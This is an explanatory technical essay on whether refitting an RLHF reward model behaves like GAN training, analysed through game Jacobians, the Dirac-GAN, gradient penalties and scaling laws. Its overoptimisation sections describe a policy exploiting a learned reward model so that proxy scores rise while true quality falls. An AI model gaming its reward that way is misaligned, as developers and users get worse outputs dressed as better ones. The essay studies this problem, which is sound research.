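# Whether Refitting a Reward Model Is a Zero-Sum Game Like GAN Training

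## GAN training, reward-model refitting and the question of whether they are the same game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Asking a person about every output would take far too long, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the policy's outputs increasingly differ from the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become unreliable. A common remedy is the refit loop, in which developers repeatedly collect fresh judgements on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy against the new version.

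A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a similar structure. A generator network produces artificial examples, usually images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which soon gained a reputation for being hard to train. The two networks can cycle indefinitely, with each update to one undoing the progress of the other.

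The resemblance suggests that RLHF might also cycle. Each new reward model might correct the policy's latest bad behaviour, only for the policy to learn another, until an old one returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) starts from uncertainty about whether refitting cures the exploitation of reward models, merely postpones it, or turns it into a recurring cycle.

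### One round of each

Write θ for the generator's parameters and φ for the discriminator's. A round of GAN training starts with a small batch of real examples and a small batch of random noise, which the generator turns into artificial examples. The discriminator D_φ gives each example y a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is real. Both networks then act on a single quantity:

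V(θ, φ) = E_data[log D_φ(y)] + E_θ[log(1 − D_φ(y))]

Here E_data is an average over real examples and E_θ is an average over generated ones. One gradient step changes φ to raise V, which pushes the discriminator's output towards 1 on real examples and towards 0 on generated ones. Another step changes θ to lower V. Many practitioners give one network more steps than the other, but Goodfellow preferred one simultaneous step for each in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017).

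For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(y) / (p_data(y) + p_θ(y)), the share of examples at y that are real. This target shifts whenever the generator changes. Ideally, the generator eventually reproduces the data exactly, at which point the share is one half everywhere and neither network can improve. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that with neural networks, V is neither convex in θ nor concave in φ, so the classical theorems that would guarantee reaching a solution do not apply.

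In the refit loop, θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. A round starts with a set of prompts. The current policy writes two responses to each, and a label source marks the better one. The label source is normally a group of people; Wolf and colleagues used a large model as a stand-in. Training then fits the reward model r_φ to these marks through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

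P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_φ(y₁) − r_φ(y₀)))

The prompt is left out of the notation. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the choices that the labellers actually made:

L(φ, θ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l))]

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The policy's parameters θ enter this loss only because the policy wrote the responses.

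Then it is the policy's turn. With the reward model frozen, reinforcement learning moves θ so as to raise

J(θ, φ) = E_θ[r_φ(y) − β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))]

π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy produces y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. On average the second term equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is therefore a cost on drifting away from the reference, with strength β.

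In both loops, the scoring network learns from the producer's latest output, and the producer learns only through the scoring network. But a discriminator's labels record where an example came from, so a generated image is labeled artificial however good it is. With a reward model, a better answer can get a higher rating, because the labels record what somebody thought of the output.

The schedules differ too. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 prompts per round, trained the reward model for five passes over the data, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They started every reward model from the same checkpoint, not from the previous round's model. Some variants kept the old comparisons in the training data, so earlier rounds could still influence the new reward model.

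### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The GAN above is an example, since the discriminator's training raises the same V that the generator's training lowers. In a general-sum game, the players' gains and losses need not cancel out. The refit loop is general-sum because nothing makes the policy's reward and the reward model's prediction error add up to zero.

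That classification only partly settles the question, because most working GANs are also general-sum. When a discriminator confidently rejects everything the generator makes, log(1 − D_φ(y)) is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. The usual fix, which Goodfellow describes, is to train the generator to raise E_θ[log D_φ(y)] instead. The payoffs then no longer cancel, but practitioners have still had to work around instability in this version of GAN training. Goodfellow also offered a cooperative reading, in which the discriminator acts like a teacher and shows the generator how real and generated data differ, but he said this reading did not change the mathematics.

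*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains in more depth where the opposition comes from. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms in which one model, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The paper recasts a GAN as an actor-critic method in an environment that randomly shows the critic either the actor's image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. The actor's images cannot affect this reward. The critic learns which features go with reward, and the actor's updates move its images towards those features. The reward does not rise, so the critic's next updates lower the value of the features the actor has just adopted.

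On this account, the antagonism arises because the actor cannot influence the reward, whereas actors and critics usually have complementary aims. A policy under RLHF can influence its reward, since a more accurate or helpful answer can win more comparisons, so the two objectives in the refit loop are arguably not strictly opposed. This is a good reason not to treat the two loops as identical, but it does not show that the refit loop stabilizes.

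### Reading the game Jacobian

Whether two learners settle depends on how they move. In idealised form, with very small simultaneous steps, the two updates are

dθ/dt = ∇_θ J(θ, φ) and dφ/dt = −∇_φ L(φ, θ)

Together they form the joint update field, which attaches to every pair (θ, φ) an arrow showing where training would take it next. An equilibrium is a point where both updates are zero. Close to an equilibrium, a small displacement of either player changes both updates roughly in proportion, and the game Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions. With one parameter per player it has four entries:

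| | per unit change in θ | per unit change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the policy's update | a | b |
| Change in the reward model's update | c | d |

The entries a and d describe how each player responds to its own displacement. The entries b and c, called the coupling, describe how each player responds to the other. In real models with billions of parameters, each entry becomes a large block of numbers, but the logic is the same.

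The matrix's eigenvalues tell us what happens after a nudge. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, worked through the one-parameter case in full. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is

λ = (a + d)/2 ± √( ((a − d)/2)² + bc )

A negative real part means attraction, so the displacement shrinks, while a positive real part means it grows. An imaginary part, which appears when the quantity under the root is negative, means rotation. Combined with a negative real part, it gives a damped spiral. Some papers write the matrix for the gradients of the losses, which reverses every sign. The equations here and below describe movement, so stability means negative real parts.

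A few made-up cases show the range:

| a | d | b | c | Eigenvalues | Movement after a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | Straight back |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | ±i | A closed circle |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 ± i | A spiral inwards |
| 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 | about −0.4, −2.6 | Back without circling |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1, −0.1 | Back without circling, perhaps after a long detour |
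| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9, −1.1 | Runaway |

Each full turn of the inward spiral leaves a little over half of the original distance. In general, rotation requires b and c to have opposite signs and the magnitude of their product to exceed the square of half the difference between a and d. Setting either b or c to zero therefore ends the rotation, however large the other is. A strong enough pull on one player alone can also end it, even when b and c are equal and opposite.

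In the runaway case, b and c have the same sign, so each player's displacement reinforces the other's, and the loop may diverge without rotating. Chasnov and colleagues found that this kind of coupling can only hurt stability, while the opposed coupling of a zero-sum game can help it.

When players have many parameters, the coupling blocks identify the type of game. In a zero-sum game, one block is minus the transpose of the other. If the blocks are transposes of each other, the game is a potential game, in which both players in effect optimize a single shared function. The companion paper on players with many parameters, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020), splits any coupling into a potential-like part and a zero-sum part. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) similarly splits the whole matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Symmetric matrices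 have only real eigenvalues, so rotation has to come from the antisymmetric part. Most games have some of each part, so the useful question about the refit loop is how much zero-sum coupling it contains and how much damping opposes it.

The KL penalty shows why this is a better question than whether the payoffs cancel. Adding such a penalty to the generator's side of a zero-sum GAN makes the game general-sum by definition. But the penalty depends only on θ, so at any given point it changes a and leaves b and c unchanged.

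This analysis holds only near an equilibrium and assumes tiny steps. With a finite learning rate η, each step multiplies a displacement by 1 + ηλ. For λ = i, that factor has size √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1, so the closed circle becomes a slowly widening spiral. Unequal learning rates rescale the rows of the matrix and, when each player has several parameters, can turn a stable equilibrium into an unstable one. The refit loop fits these assumptions even less well, because it takes thousands of policy steps against a frozen reward model. Eigenvalues can show which forces are at work in the loop, but they predict the course of any particular training run poorly.

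### Overoptimisation, the problem that refitting is meant to solve

Developers adopted refitting to limit overoptimisation, not to prevent circling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward (the reward model's score) strictly lowers the true reward. This can happen with a single reward model that is never refitted, so it is separate from circling.

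The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. Its score serves as the label function U(y), the score that the label source would give to output y. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised policies against those smaller models while tracking the true score. It rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

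R(d) = d(A − B log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and A and B are fitted constants. The true score peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1). Beyond that, further training makes the outputs worse by the judges' own standard. Gao and colleagues attribute the B term mostly to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data, which is the kind of error that fresh labels ought to reduce.

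Gao and colleagues also estimated what refitting would achieve. If k rounds share the total distance d equally, the final score rises by B·d·log k. The estimate assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It therefore treats each round as a copy of the first, starting afresh from where the last one stopped, so no round can reverse another's progress. This gives a reason to expect less overoptimisation from refitting, but it cannot show whether the loop circles, because the assumptions rule out circling. Gao and colleagues said that the assumptions needed testing.

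### The argument between Barak, Gwern and Gao

The comparison with GANs came up in an online forum discussion in late 2022. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had suggested that future AI systems would do separate jobs with separate objectives, such as writing software and testing it. If developers trained these systems jointly, as in a GAN, they would have to keep them from collapsing into an undesirable equilibrium. Barak called this well understood, but later clarified that he meant the problem was well understood, not how to solve it.

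Barak warned that whenever one model learns to evaluate outputs and another learns to score well on those evaluations, the two can drift together to an equilibrium far from anything we would call good output. He gave overoptimisation in RLHF as an example. A learned metric may be accurate on ordinary outputs, but maximising it pushes towards extreme ones, where it is no longer accurate.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning with long experience of GANs, doubted that GAN failures were a lasting problem. He cited BigGAN, a large image generator by Andrew Brock and colleagues, and Brock's view that mode-dropping, in which a generator stops producing some kinds of output, comes from a lack of variety within each training batch. Gwern wanted evidence that scale did not fix GAN failures before accepting that they remained unsolved. Another participant objected that collapse among jointly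 trained AI systems would follow quite different dynamics from collapse in GANs, and would depend on how well people could evaluate one system with the help of another.

Leo Gao, first author of the overoptimisation study, then pointed out a mismatch in Barak's example. The study had trained its reward models only on samples from the original policy, whereas a GAN discriminator constantly receives new data. Repeated refitting is closer to GAN training, and Gao expected it to reduce overoptimisation, specifically the B term. He also thought that mode collapse, in which a generator's outputs shrink to a few kinds, was largely separate from overoptimisation.

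Gao's correction seems right. Fresh data should make each reward model more accurate on the outputs the policy currently produces, but it also lets the policy affect the reward model. If the reward model is fitted once and then frozen, the policy's movement has no effect on φ, so c is zero and rotation between the two is impossible. Refitting allows c to be nonzero. Barak's warning applies whatever the result about rotation, because training can converge to a bad outcome.

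Three differences might still keep the refit loop from behaving like a GAN. First, the reward model is fitted to human labels, and people don't change their opinion of a given answer just because the policy has changed, so c could be small. Second, the objectives of the policy and the reward model are not strictly opposed, which could change the signs or relative sizes of b and c. Third, developers can consult a source of true judgements during training, which might strengthen the reward model's pull towards a fixed target and also affects whether the resting point is good. The test for each difference is whether it removes the rotation (the eigenvalues become real), damps it (the circling dies away) or leaves it unchanged.

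## Why GAN training can circle instead of converging

The original GAN is a zero-sum game whose joint update field is

dθ/dt = −∇_θ V(θ, φ) and dφ/dt = ∇_φ V(θ, φ)

Its game Jacobian has the form that Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, set out for zero-sum games in general:

| | per unit change in θ | per unit change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the generator's update | −V_θθ | −V_θφ |
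| Change in the discriminator's update | V_φθ | V_φφ |

The subscripts stand for second derivatives. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, so V_φθ is just the transpose of V_θφ, which is why the coupling blocks of a zero-sum game are negative transposes of each other. With one parameter per network, b = −c, and the eigenvalue formula becomes

λ = (a + d)/2 ± √( ((a − d)/2)² − c² )

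The coupling always lowers the quantity under the root. If a and d are both small compared with c, that quantity is negative and the parameters rotate.

We can also see this geometrically. If we measure θ and φ from the equilibrium, the squared distance θ² + φ² changes at the rate 2(aθ² + (b + c)θφ + dφ²). The middle term vanishes because b + c = 0, so the coupling only moves the pair perpendicular to the line joining it to the equilibrium, which doesn't change the distance. Only a and d can change it. In a GAN, a is zero because the discriminator at the ideal equilibrium gives every example the same score, so no generator scores better than any other. Any damping has to come from d, the discriminator's response to its own displacement.

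### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN in which d is zero as well. The real data consist of a single number, 0. The generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives an example x the score φ·x. They called it the Dirac-GAN, after the distribution that puts all its probability on one point. The objective is

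V(θ, φ) = f(φθ) + f(0)

where f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)) gives the original GAN loss. A high score here marks an example as generated, the reverse of the earlier convention, but the dynamics are the same. The real data contribute only the constant f(0), because a line through the origin scores 0 at x = 0 whatever its slope.

The updates are

dθ/dt = −φ f′(φθ) and dφ/dt = θ f′(φθ)

Both are zero only at θ = φ = 0. At that point a = d = 0, b = −f′(0) and c = f′(0), so the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. For the original loss f′(0) = 1/2, which makes them ±0.5i.

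Eigenvalues with no real part do not quite prove that training circles, since terms that the Jacobian ignores might still pull the parameters slowly inwards. In this case they don't:

d(θ² + φ²)/dt = 2θ·(−φ f′(φθ)) + 2φ·(θ f′(φθ)) = 0

Wherever the parameters start, their distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so they circle it for ever. Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator's slope rises, which pushes the generator left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The slope then has to fall and change sign before it can push the generator back, and the same thing happens from the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data will leave it if the discriminator's slope is not zero, because nothing pulls the slope towards zero.

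Real training takes finite steps. A simultaneous step of size h multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²f′(φθ)²), which is √(1 + h²f′(0)²) near the equilibrium. With f′(0) = 1/2 and h = 0.1, this is √1.0025, or about 1.00125, so a full turn takes about 126 steps and ends 17% further out. Cutting h to 0.01 reduces the widening to about 1.6% per turn, but each turn takes ten times as many steps, and no learning rate makes the distance shrink.

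Updating the networks in turn does a little better. For moderate learning rates, the eigenvalues of the combined step lie on the boundary between shrinking and growing. In simulations, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no convergence. Giving the discriminator more steps per round or a higher learning rate did not help.

### What restores convergence

The simplest remedy is to charge the discriminator for having a slope at all. A zero-centred gradient penalty subtracts

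(γ/2) E_data[‖∇_x D_φ(x)‖²]

from the discriminator's objective, where D_φ(x) is now the raw score and γ sets the strength. This version, which penalises slopes at real examples, goes by the name R1, and R2 does the same at generated examples. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to γφ²/2. The penalty sets d to −γ and leaves a, b and c alone, so the eigenvalues become

λ = −γ/2 ± √( γ²/4 − f′(0)² )

For f′(0) = 1/2:

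| γ | Eigenvalues | Movement after a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | An endless circle |
| 0.1 | about −0.05 ± 0.50i | A spiral, with 53% of the distance left after one turn |
| 0.5 | about −0.25 ± 0.43i | A spiral, with 3% left after one turn |
| 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | Back without circling |
| 2 | about −0.13, −1.87 | Back without circling, but more slowly |

The rotation disappears once γ reaches 2|f′(0)|, and increasing the penalty further only slows the return to equilibrium. A much weaker penalty is enough for convergence. At a step size of h = 0.1, any γ above 0.025 outweighs the outward drift from the finite steps. The penalty acts only on the discriminator, but the generator settles too, because the coupling keeps turning the generator's displacement into discriminator displacement, which the penalty then damps.

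R1 does not depend on θ, so subtracting it from V itself would not change the generator's update, and the game would still be exactly zero-sum. A zero-sum game can therefore converge, and can even stop rotating entirely, while the coupling remains fully opposed.

Instance noise works in much the same way. Here the developer adds random Gaussian noise to both real and generated examples before the discriminator scores them. The two sets then overlap, a steep slope produces confident mistakes, and the discriminator does best near the equilibrium with a slope close to zero. With noise of variance σ², the eigenvalues are

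λ = f″(0)σ² ± √( f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)² )

For the original loss f″(0) = −1/4, so any noise at all gives damping, and a variance of 2 or more ends the rotation.

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result for gradient penalties to general GANs. They proved that training with R1 or R2 converges when it starts near the equilibrium, if the generator can reproduce the data, the discriminator can detect any small departure from it, and the learning rate is small enough. In their image experiments, which included a model of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, training without a penalty soon collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while training with R1 remained stable.

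Regularizing the generator can also provide damping. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that ties the generator to a running average of its past parameters, and proves that the penalty gives every eigenvalue of the Dirac-GAN a negative real part.

Wasserstein GANs (WGANs), another popular remedy, do not reliably converge. They replace the original loss with f(t) = t and cap the discriminator's slope, which gives the generator a useful gradient even when its outputs are far from the data. A WGAN would converge if developers trained the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step, but in practice they take a fixed number of discriminator steps. In the Dirac-GAN with a cap of 1, the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes zero, and near the equilibrium a fixed number of steps is too few to make that change. Mescheder and colleagues proved that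 such training does not generally converge. A later variant, WGAN-GP, penalises slopes for differing from 1 instead of from 0, so the generator still receives a gradient after it has matched the data. It did not converge on the Dirac-GAN either, although developers have trained good image models with it. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, lists noise and zero-centred penalties as the ways to secure local convergence and notes that WGANs cannot guarantee it.

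### When the data supply the damping

The Dirac-GAN might seem to show that GANs need artificial damping. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had already proved that an unpenalised GAN can converge. Their result covers very small simultaneous steps near an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator scores every example zero. At such a point the discriminator's own block of the Jacobian is

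2f″(0) · E_data[∇_φ D_φ(x) ∇_φ D_φ(x)ᵀ]

The average measures how strongly the discriminator's parameters affect its scores on real data. For the linear discriminator φ·x, it is the average of x². If the real data have mean zero and variance σ², then d = 2f″(0)σ², the same as instance noise of that variance would give. In the Dirac-GAN every real example is 0, so the average is zero and there is no damping.

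The proof also requires the loss to curve downwards at zero (f″(0) < 0), which the original loss does and the WGAN loss does not. Any small change to either network must produce a correction, unless it only describes the same equilibrium in different parameters. Finally, all nearby generators must cover the same range of possible outputs as the data, which the Dirac-GAN violates as soon as θ moves away from zero. When these conditions hold, every eigenvalue has a negative real part, except those for changes that only redescribe the equilibrium. The result also covers the non-saturating loss, because its Jacobian at equilibrium is the same.

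In one example, Nagarajan and Kolter spread the data evenly between −1 and 1 and gave each network a single parameter. The original GAN converged, while the WGAN circled its equilibrium.

Photographs probably fall somewhere between these smooth distributions and the Dirac-GAN. They occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and Mescheder and colleagues argue that the discriminator can keep a slope at right angles to that part without being penalized. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) shows that a smooth but very narrow distribution can satisfy the convergence proof and still make training very slow. In its example, the data follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the generator only has to shift a matching curve into place. With σ² = 0.01, the eigenvalues are about −0.0025 ± 0.5i, so the rotation is 200 times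 as strong as the damping, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that ratio. Widely spread data can also slow convergence. If the target is 10 units from zero, another pair of eigenvalues is about −0.005 and −50. Training does not rotate in those directions, but it converges extremely slowly along the first.

Convergence also depends on the step size h. The earlier paper by Mescheder and colleagues showed that simultaneous steps converge only if h is below 2|Re λ|/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ. For the narrow bell curve the limit is 0.02, so with h = 0.1 the parameters would spiral outwards even though the idealised equations converge.

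Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* that these step errors, rather than the game itself, cause the instability. In their toy game, which had weak damping and strong rotation, ordinary steps of size 0.2 diverged. Heun's method, which uses a second gradient evaluation to follow the curve more accurately, converged with steps of the same size. They then trained image GANs with a more accurate method of this kind and a penalty on large generator gradients. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their GAN's FID was 17.7 at its best during training and 18.1 at the end. A conventional GAN with a similar architecture worsened from 21.7 at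 its best to 26.2 at the end.

However, accurate steps cannot add damping where there is none. Qin and colleagues argue that real GANs always have some damping, because part of the discriminator's loss depends only on its own parameters and the real data. The Dirac-GAN has such a term too, but it is constant and so provides no damping. Since the term's effect depends on the data and the discriminator, their argument suggests that pure rotation is unlikely in practice but does not rule it out.

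### Measuring rotation in trained GANs

Calculations on one-parameter games don't show whether large networks rotate during training. To test this, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) devised a measure called the path-angle in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the untrained networks to the best networks reached in training, and extended it slightly past them. At points along the line, they calculated the joint update and the cosine of the angle between that update and the line.

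If there is only attraction, the update points forwards along the line before the end point and backwards after it, so the cosine switches abruptly from 1 to −1. If there is only rotation, the update is at right angles to the line and the cosine is near zero, except for a bump close to the end point. The bump appears because the end point is never exactly at the equilibrium, so the line passes slightly to one side of the equilibrium and briefly runs along the circling updates. A mixture of attraction and rotation gives both a switch and a bump.

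Berard and colleagues trained GANs on a one-dimensional mixture of two bell curves, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using both the non-saturating and the WGAN-GP losses. They found a bump in the path-angle in every case. On the two image datasets, the bump came with a sign switch, which suggests damped rotation. The largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which they estimated at the end points, also had large imaginary parts. These eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss, while WGAN-GP gave more damping. It is reassuring that the two measurements agree, because the path-angle is measured along only one line through a very high-dimensional space.

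Most of the end points were stable but were not local Nash equilibria, which are points where neither network can improve its own loss by changing slightly while the other stays fixed. The generator was at a saddle point of its loss, so it could still move downhill in some direction. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its own loss. Such a point can be stable because the discriminator responds as soon as the generator starts to move downhill, and this response turns the downhill direction into an uphill one. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball resting on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep it from rolling off. The generators at these points still produced good images, so rotation or the lack of a Nash equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

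*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimated the Jacobian's eigenvalues during GAN training and interpreted the results as lightly damped rotation, which it describes as common in adversarial training.

### GANs since 2025

GANs are now much easier to train than their reputation suggests. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which does without most of the tricks that developers had accumulated. Its loss compares each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, except that here the real image is always marked as preferred. The comparison discourages the generator from dropping whole categories of output, because it is no longer enough for a generated image to cross a single boundary shared by all real images.

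Pairwise comparison alone does not stop the circling. Huang and colleagues proved that the pairwise loss can fail to converge when the data are concentrated near a single point, as in the Dirac-GAN. Adding either R1 or R2 gives every eigenvalue a negative real part, which guarantees local convergence.

The guarantee is of little use at the start of training, when the networks are far from any equilibrium. Huang and colleagues tested this with images made of three stacked digits, which come in 1,000 combinations. With R1 alone, training soon diverged, and changing the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 did not help. R1 limits the discriminator's gradients only around real images, and the gradients on generated images exploded. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the combinations with the original GAN loss and all 1,000 with the pairwise loss.

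R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of face photographs, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels it scored 2.09, slightly better than a strong diffusion model that needed 79 passes through its network to make each image. Huang and colleagues did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet or on large text-to-image tasks.

In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used an approximate version of the R3GAN loss to train models of four sizes on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Larger models did consistently better, and the largest reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 3.43 for the best comparable one-step diffusion-type model. But they had to lower the learning rate in proportion to the width of the network, and their second-smallest model diverged when they trained it at the smallest model's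 learning rate.

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) retrained SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, to produce an image in one step, using only an adversarial loss and a gradient penalty. The one-step model's FID was 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the original many-step model. An earlier version improved quickly, then began to oscillate and slowly got worse. Its discriminator received image features through a fixed random mixing, and could separate real from generated images with that mixing but not with a freshly drawn one. Li and colleagues concluded that the two networks had adapted too closely to a single view of the images. Oscillating image quality does not directly measure rotation, but the remedy again involved changing the discriminator. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps largely prevented the decline, and a stronger form of R1 made training even smoother. Li and colleagues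 say that redrawing helps balance the two networks but does not fully solve that problem.

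## How fixed human labels weaken the coupling

The best discriminator's output for an image depends on how often the generator currently produces that image. Suppose the real data have density 0.2 at some image and the generator has density 0.1 there. The best discriminator then gives the image a 67% probability of being real. If the generator starts producing the image six times as often, that probability falls to 25%, although the image has not changed.

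A reward model has a steadier target than a GAN discriminator does. Labellers would give an answer the same score, U(y), however often the policy writes it, as long as their standards do not drift with the policy's outputs. The policy does affect which answers they see, and therefore where training fits the reward model most closely. But a reward model that equals U everywhere is the best fit to any mix of answers, so changing the mix does not change the best fit.

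### The Jacobian of the refit loop

The policy's objective J is still its average score minus the KL penalty. The algebra is simplest if labellers score single outputs and the reward model minimises its squared error:

L(φ, θ) = ½ E_θ[(r_φ(y) − U(y))²]

The policy climbs J and the reward model descends L, so the reward model's update is

dφ/dt = −E_θ[(r_φ(y) − U(y)) ∇_φ r_φ(y)]

Here θ matters only through the probabilities in the average. Differentiating such an average with respect to θ multiplies each term by ∇_θ log π_θ(y), the direction in which θ must move to make y more likely. The game Jacobian is therefore

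| | per unit change in θ | per unit change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the policy's update | ∇²_θθ J | E_θ[∇_θ log π_θ (∇_φ r_φ)ᵀ] |
| Change in the reward model's update | −E_θ[(r_φ − U) ∇_φ r_φ (∇_θ log π_θ)ᵀ] | −∇²_φφ L |

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives the lower-left block, with the opposite sign, as a step in proving a different result. The eigenvalue analysis below is a calculation from the standard definitions, not a published theorem.

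The lower-left block contains the factor r_φ − U, the reward model's error. If the reward model gives every output of the policy its true score, this block is zero. The matrix is then block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. Each diagonal block consists of the second derivatives of a single function, so it is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real, which means there is no rotation near such an equilibrium. The reward model still affects the policy through the upper-right block, but to first order the policy no longer affects the reward model.

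Nothing pushes the two players away from the equilibrium either. With the error at zero, the lower-right block becomes −E_θ[∇_φ r_φ (∇_φ r_φ)ᵀ], which has no positive eigenvalues. The upper-left block has none either if the policy is at a local maximum of J. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat et al., 2019) calls a game purely adversarial if its eigenvalues are all imaginary, and purely cooperative if they are all real and attracting. By that definition, the refit loop with an exact reward model is purely cooperative, apart from any zero eigenvalues, even though its two players have different objectives.

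Developers usually refit the reward model fully instead of taking one small step, but the result still depends on the same block. Gauthier and colleagues use a formula in which the best-fitting φ moves by −d⁻¹c per unit change in θ, where c and d are the lower-left and lower-right blocks. When c is zero, a full refit after a small change in the policy returns the same reward model.

A labelled version of the Dirac-GAN makes the contrast concrete. Let the policy draw a number y from a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1. Labellers give y the score y, the reward model gives it φ·y, the reference policy is the same bell curve centred on zero, and β is 1. The updates are

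dθ/dt = φ − θ and dφ/dt = −(φ − 1)(θ² + 1)

Both are zero at θ = φ = 1, where the eigenvalues are −1 and −2. The Dirac-GAN has the same kind of linear scorer, but its eigenvalues are ±0.5i. In the labelled version, φ always moves towards 1 and never overshoots, because θ² + 1 is always positive. The policy can therefore change how fast the reward model learns, but φ still approaches 1.

Something similar holds whenever the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and some set of weights φ* reproduces U exactly. The squared distance to those weights then obeys

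d/dt ½‖φ − φ*‖² = −E_θ[(r_φ(y) − U(y))²]

which is never positive. Whatever the policy does, it cannot push such a reward model further from the truth. A deep network comes with no guarantee of this kind.

### Why a discriminator's errors never vanish

A discriminator also learns from its errors, so we can write its coupling in the same form. Let h_φ(y) be its raw score, with D_φ = σ(h_φ). For the original GAN loss,

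dφ/dt = E_data[(1 − D_φ) ∇_φ h_φ] − E_θ[D_φ ∇_φ h_φ]

Real examples have the label 1 and generated ones the label 0, so 1 − D_φ and D_φ are the sizes of the errors. Only the second average depends on the generator, and the coupling block is

−E_θ[D_φ ∇_φ h_φ (∇_θ log p_θ)ᵀ]

At the ideal equilibrium, D_φ is ½ everywhere, so its error on every generated example is ½. The discriminator stops changing there only because its errors on real examples cancel its errors on generated ones. When the generator changes, only the generated side of that sum changes, so the errors no longer cancel. In the Dirac-GAN, this error of ½ is the coupling that keeps the parameters circling.

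Each error of an exact reward model is zero, so its fit doesn't depend on errors cancelling out. A reward model too simple to represent U is more like the discriminator, because even at its best fit its errors only cancel on average.

A GAN can have a fixed target too. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, consider generators whose density p_θ(y) we can calculate, and build that density into the discriminator:

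D_φ(y) = p̃_φ(y) / (p̃_φ(y) + p_θ(y))

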